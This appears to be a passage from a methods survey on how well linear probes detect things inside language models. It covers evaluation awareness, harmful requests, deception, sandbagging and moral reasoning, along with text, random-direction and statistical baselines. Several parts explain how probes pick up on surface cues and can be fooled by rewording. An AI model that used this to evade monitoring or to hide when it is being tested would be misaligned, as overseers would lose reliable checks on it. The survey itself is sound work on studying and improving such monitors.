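| Opening lines of dialogues | Casual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Casual | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Benchmark | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting user requests in the benchmark format made the standard probe classify almost all of them as evaluations. Length is an unlikely explanation, because Devbunova had selected user requests that matched the benchmark questions in length. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in academic language but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none as evaluations, so a formal tone did not have the same effect. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the share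 classified as evaluations from 55–70% to about 94–95%, so the mistake had made the effect look smaller.

It is less clear that the 94.5% are errors, because a strict four-option question looks like a test even when the request originally came from a user, and a model might well take it for one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's four sets to test the models' own judgements. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts, where the best model tested reached only 0.622. Llama scored above 0.9 on the benchmark questions and near zero on the user requests in benchmark format. A probe that follows format may therefore reflect how the model itself judges these prompts.

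Nayan and colleagues credit the paired design with recovering a genuine signal of context, but the evidence is fairly weak. Devbunova tested the paired probe on a random fifth of the same four sets, so it may have scored 100% by recognising the sources. This explanation is plausible because the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is running a test. The paired probe also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as ordinary use. That isn't clearly wrong, since those prompts read like requests from malicious users, but it doesn't support the idea that the probe detects evaluations in general. A stronger test would train the probe on some benchmarks and their rewritten counterparts, then test it on new sources in both formats.

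### Thirty-six framings of the same task

Wording can affect a direction even when the task is identical. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, giving 36 pairs. The task text was byte-for-byte identical across framings. For each pair, Noël took the difference in means as a direction and tested it on 400 separate items. The score was the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer.

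Researchers have used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two published studies found opposite trends. Noël reproduced both trends by changing only the framing. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the combination of evaluation and ordinary-use framings. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Three combinations with the same evaluation framing but different ordinary-use framings gave +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

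A correlation across four models is fragile, but random variation in the test items doesn't explain these results. When Noël split the items in half, the trends for the 36 combinations agreed closely between the halves, with a reliability of 0.874. In two other model families, including one with six sizes, some correlations were also positive and others negative.

Noël then divided the variance in the score among the model, the framing, the test items and their interactions. Only 0.8% was due to the model. Most of the rest came from the way different models responded to different framings, so changing the framing could change which model ranked highest. The reliability of a comparison between models is

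reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf / k + σ²ₘᵢ / n + σ²ᵣ / kn)

where k is the number of framings and n is the number of blocks of test items. The variances are those due to the model (σ²ₘ), to the interaction of model and framing (σ²ₘf), to the interaction of model and items (σ²ₘᵢ), and to everything left over (σ²ᵣ). A value of 1 would mean that the comparison was perfectly repeatable. With one framing and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018. More items could raise it only to 0.021, whereas more framings could raise it to 0.541. About nine framings would reach the conventional target of 0.80 if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest.

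The 0.8% depends partly on these four models. Once Noël averaged over framings, their scores differed by only 0.023, so there may have been little difference to measure. Reliability for a single framing ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. Noël also designed the framings rather than sampling what other researchers would write, although both published correlations fall within the range these framings produced.

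The directions also varied with the framings used to build them. Two directions built with the same framings from separate halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built with different framings had an average cosine of 0.37. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the framings. Averaging directions from many framings should preserve this common part and reduce the rest, but it would not prove that the common part represents awareness of being tested.

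The 400 test items have their own surface cue, because the evaluation items are multiple-choice questions about the model's situation and the others are real user requests. A bag-of-words classifier, which sees only how often each word appears, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Shuffling the labels reduced this to 0.515, and text length alone gave 0.595. The most useful words included "choice" and "choices" for the evaluation items and "write" and "message" for the user requests. Any direction that responds to these differences would score well on the test, and Noël found that even directions with no content could recover much of the published scores.

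This weakens another result from Nayan and colleagues on the same set of items. They trained a probe on the original prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of prompts it had not seen. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, while the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 0.575 to 0.338. They concluded that the model's internal representation of evaluation does not depend on format. But if the rewrites still have multiple-choice questions in one class and requests in the other, the probe could score well by using that difference. Running a bag-of-words classifier on the rewrites would show how much of the difference remains.

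### Classifiers that see only text or metadata

A *text-only baseline* measures how well wording alone predicts the label. To build one:

1. Use the same examples, labels and folds as for the probe.
2. Turn each text into numbers. A common method, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word appears by roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of training texts and n is the number containing that word. This gives rare words more weight.
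3. Train a logistic regression on these numbers. Repeat with word pairs, short sequences of characters, and text length alone.
4. Compare the probe with the strongest text classifier on the held-out data.

The text classifier needs all the text the model has processed by the point at which the researcher takes the activation. In *Rift*, the same factual questions appear with honest answers and with lies, so a classifier given only the question would do no better than chance, while one given the whole prompt would be perfect. Leaving out text can also make a probe look better than it is after a model has written out its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes beat a text baseline only modestly before the model reasoned, but substantially afterwards. The text classifier was given only the original prompt, while the later activations could also carry information from the written reasoning,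 so a fair baseline would include that reasoning.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows how much the choice of test data matters. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions share alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos kept each type of safe question in the same fold as its unsafe counterpart, so neither the probes nor the text classifiers could learn the shared words in training. Tsatsos then tested the probes and the best text classifier on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

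| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes clearly picked up information that the text classifier missed. On OR-Bench, the Llama probe's advantage over the text classifier shrank to 0.03, while the largest Qwen model's was still 0.20. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so their false alarms were mostly on prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

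The strength of a text baseline also depends on the behaviour. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers reached 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking, where certain words are highly distinctive. On sentiment, TF-IDF reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe transferred from another model. Sentiment depends more on how words combine, as in "not bad". In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets, although both were trained on the same synthetic data. This is good evidence that the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

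A *metadata baseline* works the same way, but its inputs describe how the researcher built each example. Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied conflicts between system and user instructions, using three kinds of metadata: the type of conflict, the style of each instruction, and which of the two opposing demands was in the system prompt. A logistic regression on this metadata, without any activations, had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 because the language model followed the system prompt much more often in some kinds of conflict than in others.

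The best probe's accuracy was 0.97, which is 47 percentage points above guessing but only 17 above predictions from the metadata. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to about 0.50. This rules out some errors in the procedure, but it would not have revealed how well the metadata predicts the labels. In two other models, the probes beat the metadata predictions by 20 and 16 points.

Even the 17 points may overstate what the probe adds. The metadata classifier adds up a separate weight for each property, so it cannot learn that swapping the two demands matters for one type of conflict but not another. The study's behavioural results show that compliance varies with the combination of conflict type and assignment of the two demands. The average outcome for each combination would therefore be a stronger baseline. Holding out whole types of conflict would be a stronger test still, because the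 probe could not use what it learned in training about which of those types usually favour the user.

### Matched pairs and rewritten tests

Matched pairs remove unwanted cues before training. Florian Braun's *Excess Separability* (2026) sets a demanding standard for this in work on benchmark contamination, where a probe is used to distinguish test questions that a model saw in training from ones it did not. Someone given only the text should be unable to tell which set a question came from. Researchers can meet this standard by randomly choosing which questions to include in the model's training. It is much harder to meet for behaviours such as instructed deception, where the instruction is part of the text.

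*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a weaker form of matching. Each of its 16 pairs presents the same task once as a user's request and once as a test. The two versions match in style, length and topic, and the four datasets used to test the probe are separate from the pairs. The matching removes many cues but keeps the words that identify a prompt as a test, and Noël's results show that the choice of those words can change the direction considerably.

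Another approach is to test the same probe on altered data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes for harmful requests that were over 98% accurate on unseen examples from their training datasets. A simple classifier based on word counts was also over 95% accurate in most cases. They then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of the requests while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful, depending on the model and datasets.

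Next, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless requests from two of the datasets. The probes now correctly classified 83% to 100% of them. The classifications changed with the phrasing even though the requests were still harmless, which is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would show whether rewording is also an easy way to evade the probes.

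Deleting telltale words can have an even larger effect. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that probes for malicious intent fell from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. As with the reversed deception probes, a score this low suggests that the remaining features of the text led the probes to rate benign text as more malicious than malicious text. Training on pairs with the same vocabulary but different intent improved performance in a small pilot.

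Rewritten questions also changed the conclusion of a study of moral reasoning. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked for a direction that separates questions about whether an action follows a rule from questions about its outcomes. The examples came from four sources. When Shi held out each source in turn, the probe's accuracy was 1.000, 1.000, 0.900 and 0.517. Shi reports an average of 0.967 for the first three, but the average for all four is 0.854. The excluded fourth source is the most informative because both kinds of question begin with the same words, which removes the usual difference in their openings.

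Shi also wrote 32 new items that avoided the original templates.

| Classifier | Accuracy on original templates | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| TF-IDF, single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| TF-IDF, word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Hand-written keyword list | 0.879 | 0.750 |

The probe classified 19 of the 32 new items correctly, which is compatible with guessing. Shi emphasises the probe's lead of 0.156 over TF-IDF with word pairs, but its lead over TF-IDF with single words is 0.094, or three items. The keyword list did best because a question about rules still has to mention rules somehow, and a person can anticipate wordings that never appear in the training templates. Shi therefore limits the claim to sensitivity to how a moral question is framed, and does not claim that the model has internalised a style of moral reasoning.

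### When a text classifier ties with a probe

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both always guessing the most common class and the best classifier that uses only the prompt text. This is a sensible precaution, but a probe that fails the test might still have found the behaviour. In the two-coordinate example, a text classifier that recognises lists would match the behaviour-only probe's score on the training data, even though that probe ignores format.

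A sufficiently powerful text classifier could match almost any probe, because the model computes its activations from the text. A second language model that reads a conversation and recognises deception is also a text-only classifier, so text baselines need to be simple enough that their success indicates that surface cues are enough. Wang and colleagues found that the models they probed were 96.5% to 100% accurate when asked directly whether requests were harmful. The models could therefore tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even though a classifier using word counts did as well as the probes. The evidence that the probes relied on phrasing comes from the rewritten requests.

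The comparison can also put the probe at a disadvantage. Noël's bag-of-words classifier was trained on labelled items from the test set, whereas the directions came from other prompts. Noël therefore treats the 0.993 as evidence about the test set and does not claim that the text classifier beats the probes. A fair comparison of the two methods would train both on the same examples.

When a probe and a text classifier score equally well, a researcher can compare them on examples where the surface cue is absent or misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this with probes that predict which capabilities a question requires. On 220 questions with deliberately misleading wording, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B got all three of its predictions right 60.5% of the time. The three text baselines, which included a classifier built on sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning),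 did so 36% to 39% of the time. The probe therefore probably doesn't rely on vocabulary alone, although it could still be using cues that none of the baselines captured.

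## What a random direction scores

Text baselines show how much of a probe's score wording alone could produce, and random-direction baselines show how much an arbitrary direction could produce. If two classes of text differ in many ways, a random direction will often separate them to some extent, because its score for each activation depends on the activation's contents. Its AUROC can therefore differ from 0.5, the result of guessing, which researchers usually use for comparison. Keeping the best of several dozen layers raises the score further, and so does choosing the sign afterwards. A fair baseline is the score that directions with no relevant content get under the same procedure.

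### The AUROC of an arbitrary direction

Suppose that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance S in both classes and a difference m = μ₁ − μ₀ between the means. For any direction w, the score w·h then has variance wᵀSw within each class, and the two average scores differ by w·m. Now take one random positive example and one random negative example. The difference between their scores has mean w·m and variance 2wᵀSw, because both examples contribute. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

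AUROC(w) = Φ( w·m / √(2wᵀSw) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.

In the simplest case, all d entries of the activation vary independently and by the same amount. Let D be the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations of one entry. For a unit vector w at an angle θ to m, the formula becomes Φ(D cos θ / √2). The best direction has cos θ = 1. For a random direction, cos θ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so the value inside Φ has a standard deviation of D/√(2d).

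Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries. If the distance D between the classes is 4 standard deviations, the best direction has an AUROC of 0.998. Random directions typically score about 0.02 away from 0.5, and 95% score within 0.035 of it, so 0.5 is a reasonable baseline. If D = 40 and the researcher can choose each direction's sign, the median random direction has an AUROC of 0.62, and one in twenty exceeds 0.81. A gap of 0.625 standard deviations in each entry is enough to produce D = 40, which is plausible when the classes differ in topic, format and length all at once. A trained probe's own score is little help in telling the two cases apart, because the best direction scores 0.998 in one and practically 1 in the other.

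Random directions score even higher when a few entries vary much more than the rest and the classes differ in those entries. In the middle two rows of the table, ten entries have ten times the standard deviation of the others, and the classes differ only in those ten. Isotropic directions give every entry the same weight on average. Variance-matched directions are drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so they put more weight on those ten entries. The figures assume that there are unlimited test examples and that each direction's sign can be chosen freely.

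| Activations (4,096 entries) | Random directions | Best possible AUROC | Median random AUROC | One in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances, D = 4 | Isotropic | 0.998 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gap in ten noisy entries, D = 4 | Isotropic | 0.998 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Gap in ten noisy entries, D = 4 | Variance-matched | 0.998 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Equal variances, D = 40 | Isotropic | 1.000 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

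With variance-matched directions, the ten noisy entries determine nearly all of the score, so the space behaves as if it had about ten dimensions. If the class gap were in the other entries, the noise would mask it and random directions would score closer to 0.5.

Noël tested a version of this formula on the evaluation-awareness data described earlier. When S is not dominated by a few entries, a random direction's result depends mainly on |m|²/tr(S), the squared distance between the class means divided by the total variance. If the classes differed along only one direction, this ratio would be about 1/d. Noël measured ratios 100 to 1,000 times larger. The formula predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and the measured average was 0.599. The prediction is about the right size, but the formula doesn't explain the differences between models. The ratio varied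 by a factor of 8.2 across models, while the measured AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. Unequal covariances are one possible reason, since multiple-choice questions and free-form requests are unlikely to vary in the same way.

### The best of many layers

Selection can produce a good score even when the classes do not differ at all. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, and scores unrelated to the labels, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

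√( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀) )

With 100 examples per class, the standard deviation of a random direction's AUROC is 0.041. A researcher who tries 32 independent layers and can choose the sign will keep the AUROC furthest from 0.5. The median AUROC kept is 0.594, which is 2.30 standard deviations above 0.5. One search in twenty gives an AUROC above 0.63. The table gives the median for other numbers of layers and examples.

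| Independent layers tried | 42 examples per class | 100 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream. Noël estimated that each of the 15 models in an earlier study by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had the equivalent of 4.0 to 44.5 independent layers. Selection alone accounted for 30% of the median model's published score. Subtracting its effect lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561, so selection inflated the scores but did not create their trend with model size.

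Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured how high a probe can score on shuffled labels when only the best layer is kept. The probe had to tell prompts about 42 famous athletes from prompts about 42 invented ones, using models from Bielik, a Polish language model family. For each of four models, Brzezinka shuffled the labels 1,000 times, each time refitting the probe at every layer and keeping the best score. These best scores averaged about 0.65, and one in twenty exceeded 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. Probes fitted to the true labels scored at least 0.990, so choosing the best layer can't explain their success.

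Brzezinka trained probes to predict which of 42 famous athletes a model would describe correctly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.706 when an athlete counted as correct only if all five sampled answers passed a fairly lenient marking scheme. The same procedure gave 0.819 after a single shuffle of the labels, so a score above 0.5 is not enough here to show that the probe found a signal.

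One remedy is to choose the layer on separate examples. When Brzezinka chose it on half of the athletes and tested on the other half, the probes for famous and invented names still averaged 0.977 to 0.993. Another is to search over layers for the baseline as well as the probe. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) randomly swaps the labels within each true/false pair and repeats the entire search over 29 layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares representations across models, points out that every layer should get the same shuffle, so that the layers stay as correlated in the baseline as they are in the real data. Neither remedy is universal. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports the highest AUROC over layers and discloses that it had no separate set for choosing the layer.

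More test examples reduce sampling noise, but they don't bring a random direction's score down to 0.5 if the classes really are far apart. With D = 40 and a new random direction at each of 32 layers, the best layer's AUROC has a median of 0.85, however many examples the researcher collects.

### Control tasks and random concepts

Researchers worried about meaningless probe results well before they studied deception. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on reads the answer from the activations or learns the task by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can only succeed at this *control task* by memorising words. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as

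selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate on the real task when applied to the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, but their accuracy differed greatly on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

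The neural network could memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang therefore rejected Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers and instead compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

They also tested a network with random weights, placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. On accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

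Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they look little like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but has a single fixed label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. The paper proposes another kind of control, but Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that the two criteria are mathematically equivalent apart from irrelevant terms and mostly agree in practice. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Even so, a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as a standard baseline.

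Image researchers found a similar problem with directions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The method trains a linear classifier to separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, and uses the classifier's weights as a direction. The TCAV score for zebras is the share of zebra images for which a small step along that direction raises the network's output for "zebra".

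Kim and colleagues, who developed TCAV, warn that even a random set of images produces a direction. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images as the contrast each time, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which dots appeared to matter for zebras. But every run uses the same concept images, so a meaningless set of images could in principle give consistent scores too. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that compares the concept's scores with those of random images, which addresses this problem more directly. TCAV measures a direction's influence on the output, but the same reasoning applies to detection.

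### What each baseline keeps

Researchers have adapted these ideas into four main baselines for a direction in a language model. They should choose the layer, token, pooling method and sign for each baseline the same way they choose them for the real direction.

| Baseline | How to build it | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic direction | Draw each entry from the same Gaussian | The test activations and their labels | Any relation to the training examples or to how activations vary |
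| Variance-matched direction | Draw from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance | Also the tendency to lie where activations vary most | Any relation to the training labels |
| Label-permuted direction | Shuffle the training labels or flip random pairs, then apply the usual recipe | Also the training prompts and the recipe | The consistent link between examples and labels |
| Random-weight model | Repeat the whole experiment on an untrained copy of the model | The text, the labels and the architecture | Everything the model learned |

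The label-permuted direction is closest in spirit to a control task, but it can keep more than a researcher intends. Suppose 16 pairs all have exactly the same difference m between their two activations. If random flips leave ten differences positive and turn six negative, their average is m/4. Scaling that to unit length gives back the original direction, and a different set of flips might give its reverse. A score with free sign can't tell either of these from the real direction. More generally, the typical cosine between a flipped direction and the real one is about

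|m| / √(|m|² + V)

where m is the average difference between pair members and V is the total variance of those differences around it. The number of pairs drops out, so adding more of them doesn't help. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit steering experiments, similarly warns that sign-flipped directions need not be geometrically unrelated to the real one.

Another kind of shuffle keeps the direction and permutes the labels of the test examples. This measures sampling noise and selection over layers, but it also erases the difference between the classes, so its scores will cluster around 0.5 even on a dataset where almost any direction does well. It therefore can't show whether a direction is better than an arbitrary one. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of models that screen content for safety, uses a version that is stricter in other respects. It shuffles test labels only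 among prompts of similar length, and takes the best of 64 combinations in every shuffle. This preserves any link between length and label, so a probe that only detects length gains no advantage over the baseline.

### Random directions at chance

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports a case where random directions score near chance. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built directions from 16 matched pairs in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, then tested them on 100 prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark and 100 real user requests. At each model's best layer, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7. Random isotropic directions, drawn with ten seeds, stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of every model.

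An average of 0.5 means little here, because w and −w are equally likely draws and their AUROCs add up to 1. The average would be 0.5 even if half of the directions scored 0.9 and the other half 0.1. But the results varied only slightly between seeds, so an arbitrary direction at a given layer separates the two classes poorly on this dataset. The 0.7 is also well above what sampling noise would give for the best of 32 layers with 100 examples per class.

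The comparison still favours the learned direction, because it takes that direction's score at its best layer but averages the random directions' scores at each layer. A more even test in the same paper checked whether a prompt's score along the direction predicted how strongly the model's output showed awareness of being tested. For both learned and random directions, the researchers took the largest absolute correlation over all layers. Four of the six learned directions did worse than the random baseline. That baseline was demanding, since it was also the highest over ten seeds, and the learned directions might have no relation to what the models write. The result still shows how much a random direction's score can rise when it is also taken from the best layer.

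### Random directions that match published scores

Noël found much stronger random baselines. The published scores came from Manek (2026), who had measured evaluation awareness in four Qwen2.5 models using 204 pairs of questions with the answer letter swapped. Noël kept Manek's pairs and recipe but flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations in pair i, n is the number of pairs, and each sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The score was again the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer.

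Manek's released code contained two ways of formatting the prompts and no record of which one had produced the published numbers, so Noël tried both. Across the eight combinations of model and format, the average score of the content-free directions ranged from 70% to 116% of the published score. It exceeded the published score in two combinations, both with the 7-billion-parameter model. That model's published score was 0.190, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.69, while content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the content-free baseline with one format and almost level with it with the other. Noël counted a score as clearly above the baseline if it was two standard deviations higher, and no model's published score met that threshold in both formats.

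These flipped directions were mostly unrelated to the original, because a direction from one of Manek's pairs has a cosine of only 0.138 with the direction from all of them. But in Noël's own framings, a direction from one pair has a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction, so random flips should mostly reproduce the original or its reverse. Noël's directions fell below their label-permuted baseline in three of seven models, but that is weak evidence against them if the baseline is nearly the same direction.

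Noël also compared these directions with isotropic ones, and six of the seven scored below that baseline. An isotropic baseline can therefore be higher than a label-permuted one. Noël attributes this to the search over layers. Real directions at neighbouring layers are similar, and Noël made the isotropic ones similar too, but their similarity faded faster as the distance between layers grew. The search therefore had more independent chances to find a high score among the random directions.

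The models may still have a representation of being tested, and Noël does not deny this. If content-free directions reach 0.7 on a dataset, distinguishing them from a genuine direction that also reaches 0.7 would require better-matched test data.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from how scores below 0.5 were treated. Noël counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, while Heidari and colleagues left such scores unchanged, so their random directions had to average 0.5. Noël's scores also varied more. Their average of 0.599 at a single layer implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.12 around 0.5 before the conversion, much wider than the spread Heidari and colleagues describe. Noël's search over layers then raised the baseline further.

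Noël also averaged activations over all the tokens in a prompt, whereas Heidari and colleagues used only the last token. Averaging probably preserves differences in vocabulary and format while reducing much of the other variation. Noël's test items were multiple-choice questions and real requests, which a bag-of-words classifier could separate almost perfectly. MASK prompts and user requests differ too, but perhaps less systematically. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from them how much each difference matters.

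*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows that random directions can score well even without a search over layers. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B biographies with one year deliberately changed and told it to split them into separate claims, correcting any errors. The model restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the false one in 62. Yen then tested a probe trained on a different dataset to detect conflicts between a text and the model's knowledge. At the last layer, the probe separated the two kinds of claim with an AUROC of 0.98, but 95% of random directions at that layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91.

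At other layers, many of the probe's high scores were within the random range, as were scores as low as 0.18. Yen also regenerated all the claims five times and found that the probe's AUROC at a given layer barely changed. This stability is not evidence of a signal, because any fixed direction has a stable AUROC on similar data. Shuffling the test labels 2,000 times never matched the real scores, but this only confirmed that the two kinds of claim differ.

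Yen's result is a reason for some caution about the role-play probes that scored 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging. Their standard errors are small enough to rule out sampling noise, but an arbitrary direction could score as far below 0.5, just as precisely, if sandbagged and honest answers differ in enough ways. The scores were below 0.5 in all five models, which is somewhat better evidence of a common cause. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side of 0.5, independently of the others, all five would fall on the same side about one time in sixteen.

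### Why an isotropic baseline is a low bar

In a high-dimensional space, almost any direction slightly related to the class difference beats isotropic random directions. In the example with 4,096 equal variances and D = 4, a direction at 84 degrees to the best one is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.61. Yet its cosine with the best direction is 0.1, more than six standard deviations above the mean for random directions. Beating random directions shows only that a direction is related to the difference between these two sets of examples, which could be a difference in length or format.

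Isotropic directions are also drawn without regard to how activations vary, but a learned direction is computed from activations and tends to follow their main patterns. In Yen's experiment, only the last layer beat isotropic directions after a correction for testing 21 layers. When Yen instead drew the random directions from the covariance of the claims' activations, their scores spread more widely and the last layer no longer stood out.

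Variance-matched and label-permuted directions are usually more informative, but a direction that tracks only a surface cue can beat them too. Testing a probe on a copy of the model with random weights gives some protection against this, because even an untrained network carries information about which tokens are in the text. If a probe on the untrained copy does equally well, the score can be explained without anything the model learned. If the trained model does better, training made the distinction easier for a probe to detect, though the distinction could still be one of topic or style.

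## Paired significance tests and what counts as a sample

When a direction scores 0.75 and its baseline scores 0.73, the direction may be better, or the test examples may happen to suit it. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The result depends on whether the researcher pairs the two sets of scores, and on whether the sample is the examples, the datasets or the random directions.

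### Comparing scores dataset by dataset

Suppose a researcher tests two directions, A and B, on the same eight datasets, none of which was used to train either direction. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.753 |
| Direction B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.731 |
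| A − B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.021 |

An unpaired t-test compares the gap between the means with the spread within each row. For K datasets, with variances s²_A and s²_B,

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √( (s²_A + s²_B) / K )

Each row has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so t is only about 0.36, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 70% of the time. But most of the spread comes from the datasets, which differ in difficulty for both directions alike. A paired test removes it by working with the differences d, which have a standard deviation s_d of only 0.008:

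t = (mean of d) / (s_d / √K) = 7.2

The gain comes from the correlation r between the two rows, because

s²_d = s²_A + s²_B − 2r·s_A·s_B

Here r is 0.997. Even a correlation of 0.5 would halve the variance if the two rows varied equally. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired tests for comparing language models on the same questions, because models tend to agree on which questions are hard.

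A t-test on eight numbers assumes that they come from a roughly Gaussian distribution. A *sign-flip test* needs only independent differences that would be equally likely to take either sign if A and B were equally good. The researcher flips the signs in every possible combination, 256 for eight datasets, and counts how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. Only two do, the original signs and the same signs all reversed, so p = 2/256, or 0.008.

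The sign-flip test uses the size of each difference. If A had lost to B by 0.01 on dataset 4, six combinations of signs would be at least as extreme as the real one, and p would be 0.023. A *sign test*, which counts only wins and losses, would give 0.07. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* uses size only to rank the differences, ignoring their signs, and then compares the total rank of the wins with that of the losses. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two classifiers across datasets and the Friedman test for comparing more than two.

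With K datasets, the smallest two-sided p-value that any of these three tests can give is 2/2ᴷ. For five datasets the minimum is 0.0625, so the result cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large or consistent the gaps are. For three datasets, the number in Kumar's deception tests, the minimum is 0.25. A one-sided test would halve these figures, but it is fair only if the researcher chose the expected winner in advance.

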